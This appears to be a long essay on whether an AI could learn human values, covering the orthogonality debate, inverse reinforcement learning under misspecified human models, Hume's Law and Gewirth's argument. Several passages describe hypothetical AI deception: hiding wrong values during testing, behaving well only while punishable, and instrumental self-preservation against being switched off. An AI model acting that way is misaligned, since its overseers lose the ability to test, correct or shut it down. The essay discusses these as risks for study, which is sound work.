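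When an AI's makers set its goal may matter as much as how they set it. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* points out that if an AI might suddenly become uncontrollable as it learns, its makers have to set its goals before it learns anything, so they cannot use what it later understands. If it improves gradually, they can stop its learning while it is still weaker than they are and use its understanding of their wishes to define its goal. According to the post, deep networks seem to learn gradually enough for this, at least below human level. If so, Hibbard and Loosemore were right that an AI's intelligence could help its makers specify what they want, though the makers would still have to connect that intelligence to its goal.

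Sotala at first did not understand Loosemore's argument, partly because he knew he had not assumed the design Loosemore criticised. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, he accepts much of the argument. He imagines programmers training an AI on increasingly open-ended tasks, such as writing a sonnet and explaining why "a spring day" would not fit the first line. An AI that could do this would be using a lot of context to work out what people mean. If it might still interpret "make people happy" as "put everyone on a drip", it would have failed earlier tests, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

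Sotala concludes that Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm conflated two claims in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. One is that an AI can be dangerous without hostility, by being indifferent to things people care about. He thinks nearly everyone would accept this, since people build houses on ants' nests without hating ants. The other is that making an AI care about human values in the right way is very difficult. The examples of absurdly literal machines do not support this second claim. Sotala used to make it but now defends only a weaker version, that values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts.

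He gives several reasons why an AI that understands human values might not act on them. It could behave well only because humans can punish it, as some powerful people do until nobody can hold them to account. Its needs might also differ from ours, so its values could drift away from human ones even if they started out the same. For example, someone who loves meat has a motive to resist the idea that animals matter as much as people, but an AI that does not eat has no such motive. An AI with the wrong values could also hide them during testing to stop its makers from changing them. In Sotala's account, the AI learns both its concepts and its goals through training, and its makers cannot easily tell which of several possible sets of values it has acquired.

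### People who understand others without caring about them

Sotala spoke to someone who scored very high for psychopathic traits and said they had no emotional empathy. Until quite late in life, this person thought that people who were hurt cried deliberately to get sympathy. They learned the truth only when they asked a partner who was crying in their arms whether it was some kind of game. They had been popular and even charismatic all along. A person can evidently behave as expected while badly misunderstanding what others feel, so an AI's conduct may also be a poor guide to its values.

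The more telling cases for the orthogonality thesis are people who understand others well and exploit them. In a comment to Campolo, Steven Byrnes described sociopaths who learned what other people value and used it to manipulate them. He also asked whether a society made up only of high-functioning sociopaths would gradually become more liberal, and leaned strongly towards no. In *If Anyone Builds It*, *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?* similarly argues that no number of ethics lectures will change someone who is not moved by morality or empathy. It adds that ChatGPT seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication, but has still talked some of them out of taking it.

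If these stories are accurate, they are good evidence against the claim that every intelligent being who understands morality will act on it. They are weaker evidence about what an AI would do. Psychopaths differ from other people in more than one way, and some may not fully understand the morality they ignore. When a reader raised the case of psychopaths, Campolo said he had not studied it closely and that such evidence is hard to interpret.

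His main answer was that he had never claimed all intelligent agents would be moral. He claims only that at least one well-designed agent would come to know what is good and act on it, and that it probably belongs to a larger class of such agents whose size is hard to guess. This claim is compatible with the existence of any number of psychopaths. It is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows for any number of saints, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, then so can the goal of doing whatever turns out to be good.

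Both are claims about what is possible, so neither establishes which agents people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk often defend the modest claim that a clever AI *could* be hostile, then argue as if they had shown that it probably *would* be. This criticism is fair where it applies, because the chance of a bad outcome depends on how developers choose and instil goals, which Bostrom's thesis does not settle.

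It may also depend on how much developers need to instil. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and that the most important motives for this are those that make an AI reject opportunities to go rogue. Such an AI would not need to share all of the woman's values. But it would have to be unwilling to lie to her even when the chance of discovery was only 5%, and understanding why she would object would not be enough to make it unwilling.

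## How far errors in the model of human reasoning spoil what is inferred

Even if the household AI's designers manage to give it the goal of bringing about whatever the woman values, it still has to find out what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot do this from her behaviour without a model of how she chooses. Nobody has an exact model, so the designers will have to use an approximate one and hope that it leads to approximately the right values.

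Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, have worked out when that hope is justified. They are mainly interested in AIs that need to know what someone really wants, which is more than most practical uses of reward inference require. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Good routes are useful even if the model is wrong about why drivers prefer them, but an AI that creates situations nobody has faced before depends much more on getting the reasons right.

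### Which differences between reward functions are harmless

A reward function is identifiable if, given a model of how the person chooses, no other reward function would have produced the same behaviour. Hardly any are, but many of the differences between reward functions that produce the same behaviour do not matter. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

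- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** moves reward between earlier and later steps. It replaces R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in *s′*, with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ is the discount rate, the weight a person gives to the next step compared with the present one, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day and Φ is 10 when the woman has tablets in the house and 0 otherwise. Fetching the tablets today then gains 9, and everything she could do with them tomorrow loses 10. The total change is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so she has no reason to act differently.
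- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of one action. If a tablet works half the time, a reward of 2 whatever happens is the same on average as 4 when it works and 0 when it fails.

If the woman is noisy-rational, and the AI knows her discount rate and how the world responds to her actions, her behaviour determines her reward function up to these changes. The programmers have to add a rule to pick one of the equivalent functions, such as the rule in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) that doing nothing is always worth 0. The choice of rule makes no difference when the AI compares policies in the same environment, but it can matter if the environment changes, because shaping and redistribution are harmless only for a particular discount rate and particular chances of each outcome.

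### Which errors each model tolerates

In Skalse and Abate's framework, the AI assumes one model of how people turn rewards into choices, but the person it observes follows another. The AI has unlimited data, so it knows the person's policy, and it finds a reward function that would produce that policy under its assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the error if every reward function the AI could infer this way is good enough. Good enough can mean ranking all policies correctly or, less strictly, just identifying the best ones.

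| Model the AI assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational choice | None | None |
| Noisy-rational choice | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy, which adds a bonus for varied choices | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

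By the looser standard, the noisy-rational model seems to work even if the woman makes mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as the best action is her most common choice in every situation. But many biases matter because they break this condition. If she wants relief but an exaggerated fear of addiction makes her refuse the tablet on eight evenings in ten, her most common choice is the wrong one, and the AI will conclude that refusing is best.

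Under either standard, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers usually pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily. But both standards require exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate presumed that an AI with nearly the right rate would learn a reward function with similar best policies. They left that question for later work.

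### When a small error does great damage

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nobody can rely on this. They measure how wrong a reward function is by removing the harmless differences between it and the correct one, then taking half the straight-line distance between what remains. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is close to 0.5 for almost all pairs, since most have little to do with each other. This distance also limits how much someone can lose when an AI pursues the wrong function.

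They prove that if the AI's discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. The reason is that potential shaping is harmless only at the rate the AI assumes. Suppose the woman can start a two-day treatment or do nothing, which is worth 0. With invented numbers, here are two reward functions that the AI might infer:

| | First day | Second day | Total at a rate of 0.90 | Total at a rate of 0.89 |
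|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest function | 0 | −5 | −4.5 | −4.45 |
| Extreme function | 900 | −1,005 | −4.5 | 5.55 |

An AI that assumes a rate of 0.90 cannot tell these functions apart and has no reason to try. But if the woman's rate is really 0.89, the modest function implies she should avoid the treatment, while the extreme one implies she should start it.

A day's treatment is unlikely to be worth 900 to someone who will lose 1,005 the next day. The error here is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the amount of reward that shaping has moved, or 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the programmers could rule out shifts larger than 10, the error would be at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of the worst cases, but the restricted set still has to contain the woman's real reward function. To decide which rewards are too extreme for a person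 to have, the programmers must already assume something about what people value.

Errors about how the world works cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid whose floor may be slippery, which would make the agent sometimes slide diagonally. They construct two reward functions that both favour moving right if the floor is slippery. If it is not, one still favours moving right but the other favours moving left. An AI that is wrong about the floor can therefore infer the opposite of the agent's real goal. The woman's fear of addiction could mislead the AI in much the same way if the AI wrongly assumes that she knows the true risk.

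Tiny errors about behaviour can also be serious. If a noisy-rational woman accepts the tablet on 50.1% of evenings, she prefers to accept it, but at 49.9% she prefers to refuse, so a few miscounted evenings would reverse the conclusion. This seems unimportant if she is almost indifferent, but she may care a great deal about the outcome and be very bad at choosing. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects every model in which small changes to the rewards produce small changes in behaviour, and that excluding very small reward functions does not remove it.

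These theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but don't show how often an AI with a slightly wrong model would make a large mistake. Skalse and Abate recommend using reward inference cautiously, examining the reward functions it produces and combining it with other kinds of evidence. That seems right. An AI that could also talk to the woman would probably discover that she does not value a day's treatment at 900, if it could trust what she said.

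### People who are impatient in the short run

The theorems so far assume that people discount exponentially, so that a reward *t* days away has a weight of γ^t. Many experiments suggest that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and more slowly later. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what an AI could learn from a hyperbolic discounter if it knew her exact discount function.

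They describe someone who can buy a gym membership (worth −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). Going home at any point is worth 0. With *k* = 1, before buying the membership she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she wants to follow it. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

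What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type and do not try to determine which type best matches real people.

Suppose the AI knows that the woman is naïve and sees her buy the membership and go home. The rewards above explain this, but so do others. For example, buying a membership might be worth +1 to her because she likes having one, while exercising is worth −1 and the benefits are worth nothing. Under both sets of rewards, she values the purchase at 1 before buying and exercising at −1 afterwards. Even if her choices were noisy, she would make each one just as often under one set as under the other, so more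 data would not help the AI tell them apart.

An AI trying to correct her impatience should act differently depending on which explanation is right. With exponential discounting at a rate of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 in Skalse and Abate's version, so the AI should encourage her to go. In the version where she just likes having a membership, exercising is worth −1, so the AI should leave her alone.

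Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is almost unavoidable. In nearly every environment where each episode ends after a limited number of steps, any reward function has another that produces the same behaviour in the impatient person but different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is an exponential rate that exactly matches the weight she gives to the next step, and even then the problem arises in some environments. Unlike in the case of a wrong discount rate, the AI's model of her is correct here, but the AI still can't reliably work out from her behaviour what she would do if she were more patient.

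Someone also has to decide whether the AI should correct her impatience. It could serve the plan she makes at home, the choice she makes at the gym, or the choice she would make if she discounted the future exponentially at some rate. The AI cannot learn from her behaviour which of these expresses her values.

### Learning how people choose

Researchers have tried to avoid some of these errors by making the models more realistic. Some added particular biases by hand, while Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the model of human choice from data. An AI that learns the model this way still needs something besides behaviour, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. For instance, it could watch the woman play cards for known stakes, measure her biases, and assume that they also affect her decisions about tablets. But someone who judges the odds well at cards may still have an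 exaggerated fear of addiction.

More recent papers mostly no longer attempt a complete model of human bias. They replace one unrealistic assumption about people with a weaker one, and prove or measure what an AI can learn under it.

People are often still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who experiences the reward of each choice, while the AI sees only what she chooses. In one version, they assume only that she has "no regret", meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, approaches zero over time. The AI can then simply guess that her last choice is best. If her total loss over *T* choices is at most f(T), the total loss from following the AI's guesses is at most 1 + f(T).

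For example, suppose the woman is trying out several remedies, a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the loss, and her total loss over T evenings is at most 2√T. Over 100 evenings, the total loss from the AI's guesses is at most 21, or 0.21 an evening. Over 10,000 evenings, it is at most 201, or about 0.02 an evening.

The AI may learn little else, because once she has settled on a heating pad, her behaviour no longer shows whether tablets are almost as good or much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably infer such differences from the behaviour of a no-regret learner. If the heating pad broke, an AI would need to know these differences to choose an alternative for her.

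A stronger result holds for a person who always chooses with some noise and whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. By counting how often she chooses each remedy, the AI can estimate how much better one is than another, and its average error shrinks toward zero. The AI must know her β and the sum of all the rewards to do this. Neither version of the assumption fits a woman whose dread of tablets never fades, because she goes on losing about the same amount every evening and her estimates never become accurate.

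### Learning from people who never choose well

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows for people who never become good at choosing. It assumes that several people share the same goal, and that the AI has a correct upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. The AI rules out every reward function under which any of them would be doing worse than their limit allows, and keeps the rest.

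What the AI infers depends heavily on the limits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose taking the tablet is worth 0.8 to the woman and refusing it 0.2, and she refuses on 80% of evenings. She gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 on average, which is 0.48 less than the best policy would give her. If the programmers say that she falls short by at most 0.1, the AI will conclude that taking the tablet is better than refusing by at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. This rules out the real difference, which is 0.6.

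A limit of 0.5 would be correct but not very informative. The AI would learn that the tablet's advantage is at most 0.625, but it could not rule out any of the cases where refusing is better. It could learn more from a neighbour with the same values who takes the tablet on 95% of evenings, if it knew that the neighbour fell short by at most 0.05. Refusing could then be better by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. From the two people together, the AI could infer that the tablet's advantage is between −0.053 and 0.625.

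Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove a general bound of the same kind. If the AI adopts any of the remaining reward functions, the truly best policy will fall short of that function's own best policy by at most

‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

Here *d* records how often a person takes each action in each state, *d\** is the same record for the best policy, and ε is the person's limit. The AI can use whichever person, or weighted average of several people, gives the smallest total. For the neighbour, the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is looser than the 0.053 above but correct.

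Another of their theorems applies even if nobody is close to the best policy, provided people's mistakes are varied enough that each seriously wrong reward function is ruled out by somebody's behaviour. The limits on how far people fall short also have to be fairly tight. They construct cases where two standard methods keep a fixed error even as their own bound shrinks towards zero. Experiments on small grids and on training language models agreed with the theory, but the limits may be hard to find in real life, because someone has to know a good deal about what the woman wants to say how far she falls short.

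### Choosing what to observe

More varied evidence can resolve some ambiguities without a better model of the person. In the gym example, the AI could offer the woman a membership card that doesn't let her into any gym. She would probably take it if she just likes having a membership, and decline it if she wants the benefits of exercise.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of such tests. Earlier work had shown that observing an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can reveal a reward function that also works in others. Their AI first cycles through all the available environments until it has a reliable estimate of the reward function, then asks for a demonstration wherever it expects to learn the most. After *n* rounds, the loss from using its estimate in the worst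 of the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

The assumptions are strong, since the expert has to be noisy-rational with a known β and the reward has to be a weighted sum of features the AI already knows, such as pain, alertness and cost. If the model of the expert is wrong, the error includes an extra term proportional to how far the expert falls short of what the model predicts. This is much milder than Skalse and Abate's worst case, probably because the limits on the reward function exclude most of their extreme examples. But more demonstrations do not remove the extra term, so if the woman dreads tablets in every environment, the AI will keep mistaking some of the dread for a preference.

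Knowing someone's goal is also not always enough to predict what she would do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI agents. In one example, a medical AI knows exactly how well each of two treatments works for ordinary patients, and an observer sees both its decisions and the results. The observer still cannot predict which treatment the AI would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the observer has seen, and they favour different treatments. The same difficulty presumably applies when an AI tries to predict people.

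### Foresight that varies with the situation

A model of human choice can also be wrong about how far ahead people look. Standard methods assume that people consider all future rewards, but time pressure, for example, makes them plan less far ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that a person has a single reward function but adds up its rewards over a limited number of steps that varies with the situation, with a rougher estimate for everything after that.

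Their system trains several planners on the same reward function, each with a different depth of foresight, and learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In episodes held out from training, it predicted people's actions correctly 64.7% of the time for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking. A standard method with unlimited foresight was correct 54.9% and 62.9% of the time. The depths it inferred also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness.

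This is good evidence that the model describes human planning better than the standard one does. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because the model learned a reward function consistent with the one the standard method had already found. Most of the improvement seems to have come from how it models planning.

### Whether any of this removes the normative assumption

A good fit to people's behaviour is surprisingly poor evidence that an AI's assumptions about them are right. If the AI could check its assumptions this way, the programmers would not have to get them right in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the noisy-rational model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, if the AI sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the woman refuses the tablet on 80% of evenings,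 refusing gets a reward of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, taking it gets ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, and the model predicts her behaviour perfectly. This is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, in which all she wants is to do what she does. The resulting reward function is well defined, but it may not describe what she values.

A stricter test is to require one reward function to explain her behaviour in many environments. Some wrong models would fail it, but like the test with the doctor's good news, it could not distinguish a constant dread from a dislike of tablets.

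All of the recent methods therefore rely on a normative assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that people's choices improve by the standard of their own values. Villin and colleagues assume that departures from the best action are random noise, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume limits on people's mistakes. Kim, Jeong and colleagues state that inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the person plans. Programmers would have to give a formally specified agent one of these assumptions, a list of states and actions and, for some methods, the features that people might care about.

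The recent work suggests that the premise can be fairly modest. "She falls short of her best policy by at most 0.5" is much easier to defend than a complete list of the woman's biases, and a programmer could choose a generous limit to be safe. But the AI would then learn less from each person, so it would need to observe more people, or more varied situations, before it could act with confidence.

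## Whether the badness of suffering can be derived from facts or logic

Suppose the household AI has observed enough people, with a good enough model of how they choose, to know what everyone values. It can derive that the woman wants her pain to stop and that nearly everyone believes suffering is bad. But if its goal is to do what is good, it still has to derive "suffering is bad" from "people believe suffering is bad", and people have often agreed on moral questions and been wrong.

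The AI could validly derive that suffering is bad by adding a premise such as "what nearly everyone believes about suffering is true", but it could not justify that premise from observation and logic alone. Philosophers have looked for better starting points in logic, what it means to act for a purpose, how pain feels, and what the word "bad" refers to.

### What logic allows

In 1739, David Hume complained that writers on morality moved without explanation from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. He could not see how the second kind of claim followed from the first. Philosophers now use the name "Hume's Law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion.

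The logician Arthur Prior published a famous counterexample in 1960. Here it is with tablets, where both arguments are valid:

- **Argument A.** The tablets are in the cupboard. Therefore, either the tablets are in the cupboard or someone ought to relieve the woman's pain.
- **Argument B.** Either the tablets are in the cupboard or someone ought to relieve the woman's pain. The tablets are not in the cupboard. Therefore, someone ought to relieve the woman's pain.

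The "either ... or" sentence is the conclusion of A and a premise of B. If it is normative, A derives a normative conclusion from a plain fact. If it isn't, B derives one from two premises that are not normative. Hume's Law seems to fail either way.

This would not help an AI learn anything about morality. If it believes the mixed sentence only because it thinks the tablets are in the cupboard, it has to give the sentence up when it finds the cupboard empty, so it can never use B. To keep believing the sentence, it would need another reason to think that someone ought to relieve the pain, and that reason would be a moral one.

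Logicians still want to know what is wrong with the counterexample. As Brown notes in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, Prior assumes that every sentence is either moral or nonmoral. In 2010, Greg Restall and Gillian Russell proved a version of the law that put mixed sentences in neither class. Russell later thought that this version left out too much. The mixed sentence is equivalent to "if the tablets are not in the cupboard, someone ought to relieve the woman's pain", which sounds like a moral claim.

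In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell uses a logic with a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world and some of which are labeled "superb". "It ought to be that *q*" is true when *q* is true in every superb world. She calls a sentence normative if changing which worlds are superb, without changing any fact in any world, can turn it from true to false. Her theorem is that premises that are not normative do not entail a normative conclusion, unless every such change leaves the conclusion true whenever the premises are true.

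Suppose an argument's premises are true and do not depend on which worlds are superb, but some change in which worlds are superb would make its conclusion false. After that change, the premises are still true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

In the woman's case, two possible worlds might differ only in whether someone relieves her pain. Someone ought to relieve it if only the world with relief is superb, and nobody ought to if only the other world is. The facts are the same whichever world is superb, so they do not entail that anyone should help her. More facts, such as measurements of her nerves or a survey showing that everyone believes her pain is bad, make no difference, because they do not settle which worlds are superb.

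Russell can also explain Prior's arguments. The mixed sentence is normative because its truth depends on the superb worlds when the cupboard is empty. Argument A falls under the exception, since the mixed sentence is true under any standard if the tablets are in the cupboard. Argument B starts from a normative premise, so it is not a counterexample to the law.

Other arguments fall under the exception too. In 1964, George Mavrodes pointed out that if "ought" implies "can", then the fact that nobody can relieve the woman's pain entails that nobody is obligated to. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", and concluded that Hume's Law is false. This entailment holds in Russell's logic but falls under the exception. It oddly implies that if the woman's pain were unavoidable in every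 possible world, it ought to occur, because it would also occur in the superb worlds.

Leaving the superb worlds as they are counts as one of the permitted changes, so the exception covers every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion. The theorem is therefore more of a test for such arguments than a ban on them. Facts entail a moral conclusion only if they make it true under every moral standard that the logic allows. "Someone ought to relieve her pain" fails this test. A formally specified agent could run the test and would correctly conclude that logic and the facts do not commit it to helping her.

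Moral knowledge might still come from non-deductive inference or from something like observation. Russell uses the same theorem to prove that premises about the past and present do not entail conclusions about the future, with a similar exception, yet people make good predictions about the future. Charles Pigden, who defends a different version of Hume's Law, adds that no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that do not mention them, but people know about hedgehogs from seeing them.

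The other way to derive the badness of suffering is from definitions. "He is unmarried" does not follow from "he is a bachelor" by logic alone, but anyone who knows what "bachelor" means can infer the second from the first. Russell's logic allows any non-empty set of worlds to be the superb ones. But if it is part of the meaning of "bad" that suffering is bad, some of those sets are not really possible.

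### From acting for a purpose to respecting others

The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he could reach a moral principle without any moral observations. In his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*, he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of self-contradiction, respect the freedom and well-being of everyone else who does. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. The argument takes him nearly 400 pages, but its main steps are these:

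1. I act for some purpose.
2. My purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, meaning that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent has the same right.

An AI that only maximises the number of tablets the woman takes can accept the first four steps, because it cannot supply tablets if someone locks it in a cupboard or lets it break down. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) compares this part of the argument to the familiar claim that almost any AI would try to preserve itself and gain resources, whatever its final goal.

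Step 5 is harder. The AI can calculate that it will deliver fewer tablets if its owner switches it off, but it doesn't follow that the owner *ought* not to switch it off. If the AI did accept that it has a right just because it is an agent, consistency would give it a reason to grant other agents the same right.

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller set out Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step. They wanted to show that a computer can handle a complicated ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they report that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

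To make the argument valid, they had to add several premises that Gewirth had not stated. Their proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, includes these:

- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent, so that an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view.
- If something is possible, and it is true almost by definition that an agent finds it good, then it ought to come about.
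- If something ought to come about, it ought to be possible in the circumstances.
- Something is impossible in the circumstances exactly when someone is interfering with it.

They also assume that an agent can have freedom and well-being or lack them, because nothing unavoidable can be obligatory in their logic.

The last premise on the list is strange because it also applies in reverse. If an illness made the woman's well-being impossible, the premise would imply that somebody was interfering with it. A better definition of interference might fix this. The premise about what ought to come about is more important because it introduces the "ought". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest premise they had found that could do this. They limited it to things that an agent finds good almost by definition, since a premise covering everything an agent finds good would be much harder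 to believe.

Even the limited premise supplies most of the argument's moral content. In their comments on the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first describe the obligation as one an agent has to pursue their own freedom and well-being, and on the next line as one that other people have. Their "ought" cannot express this difference, because it says that something ought to be the case without saying who ought to bring it about. But the first obligation does not imply the second. A burglar ought to wear gloves, given what he wants, but it does not follow that anyone else ought to let him wear them.

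The Isabelle proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a separate program found that the premises do not contradict one another. Neither result shows that the premises are true. A tablet-maximising AI could apparently reject the premise that supplies the "ought", and accept everything else, without contradicting itself. Gewirth needed to show that such an AI would contradict itself.

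Kornai had asked for a formal proof of Gewirth's principle because he hoped to use it to make AI safe without having to specify human values or know anything about an AI's utility function. He hoped the principle would bind AIs in the same way that mathematics prevents any AI from squaring the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals. But the theorem about circles limits what an AI can do, while a theorem about rights would limit only what it can do without contradicting itself. An AI that ignored the theorem about rights could still lock the woman in her room.

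Kornai saw this difficulty. He admitted that the pain of contradiction is fairly mild, and that people live with contradictions all the time. He also worried that an AI might not recognise humans as agents, much as people might see goldfish as automata if they believed that goldfish have a three-second memory. A loose group of AIs might even deny that there was a single "I" for the argument to start from.

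In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) rely on the Isabelle proof and propose building AIs that combine a theorem prover with learned drives. They argue that an AI's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, whereas its rationality should only increase. They do not assume that reasoning will automatically control the drives, and want to test different designs in a closed environment where the AIs can only prove theorems. They describe much of this as a research plan. The research might show how to make a system act on its deductions, but the system would still need a reason to accept the added premises.

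Even if Gewirth's argument worked, it would not establish that suffering is bad. Its conclusion is that agents' well-being must be protected because they need it to act. The woman's back pain would count to the extent that it stopped her from pursuing her purposes. The argument does not directly cover the pain of a creature that can suffer but cannot act for a purpose.

### From how pain feels to what is bad

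If moral knowledge comes from something like observation, pain is the obvious place to look. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit both held that the nature of agony gives people a reason to want it to stop, whatever else they want. Nagel added that this reason does not depend on whose agony it is. In her dissertation under Nagel, *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism* (2008), Sharon Hewitt Rawlette went further and identified badness with part of the feeling itself.

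She later summarised her view in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*. Her argument runs roughly as follows, where "intrinsically bad" means bad in itself, apart from any effects:

1. Suffering has a felt quality that nobody can describe accurately without calling it bad.
2. Having this quality is what it means for something to be intrinsically bad.
3. So suffering is intrinsically bad.
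4. Nothing in this badness makes it matter only to the person who feels it.
5. So everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, whoever feels it.

To support the first premise, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the scientist writes down colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that can only be described by calling one good and the other bad. If that is right, some descriptions are already normative, and Hume's Law is no obstacle, because an accurate description of the woman's pain would include its badness.

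A well-known argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore challenges the second premise. Moore argued that whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. For example, "Is pleasure good?" seems like a real question, unlike "Is pleasure pleasant?" Rawlette replies that the first question seems open only because "good" has several meanings. In her view, a torturer's pleasure is good in itself but bad overall, because a person who enjoys torture is a danger to everyone. She thinks anyone who called unpleasant feelings intrinsically good in every way would have to be talking about other feelings.

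That reply is fairly good, because it would be hard to understand someone who said that agony was wonderful in itself. But it supports only a modest reading of "bad", and step 5 depends on a stronger one. Someone who says "her pain feels awful to her, and that gives me no reason to do anything" sounds callous, but not confused about the meaning of "pain".

Rawlette offers several reasons for thinking that pain matters to everyone. One is that when she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who could help ought to, not just that she has a reason to act. She assumes that other people's pain is similar. An AI could accept this as an accurate report of how pain seems and conclude only that people in pain think others ought to help them.

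Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, defends a similar view about pleasure by asking which ways of forming moral beliefs people can trust:

1. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are likely to be true.
2. Looking inward at experience reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable independently of this one.

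*The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024) concludes that pleasure is the only thing people know to be good. It supports its third premise by pointing to how widely people disagree about morality. If ten groups of equal size hold ten incompatible views about honour, at least nine people in ten are wrong, so whatever produced their views is not reliable. The paper recommends giving up every moral belief except that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. It treats these remaining beliefs as no less objective because experience is private. Pleasure is "subjective" in that it is inside the mind, but facts about it do not depend on anyone's attitude towards it.

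In the second premise, Sinhababu compares the goodness of pleasure to the volume of a sound, which people can also notice by attending to their experience. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects this kind of argument in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). He argues that if the value of pleasure is a non-natural fact separate from the pleasure itself, then direct contact with the feeling does not include contact with its value, and people still need some way to detect that value. Rawlette can avoid this objection because she holds that the badness of suffering is the feeling itself, but she then has to explain why one person's feeling gives everyone else a reason to act.

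### Testing the argument from experience

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, recognise a pinprick as painful but are not bothered by it. Rawlette cites similar effects from morphine, lobotomies and certain brain lesions. These cases show that the sensation of pain can occur without its unpleasantness, so an AI that defined suffering by signals from damaged tissue would be measuring the wrong thing.

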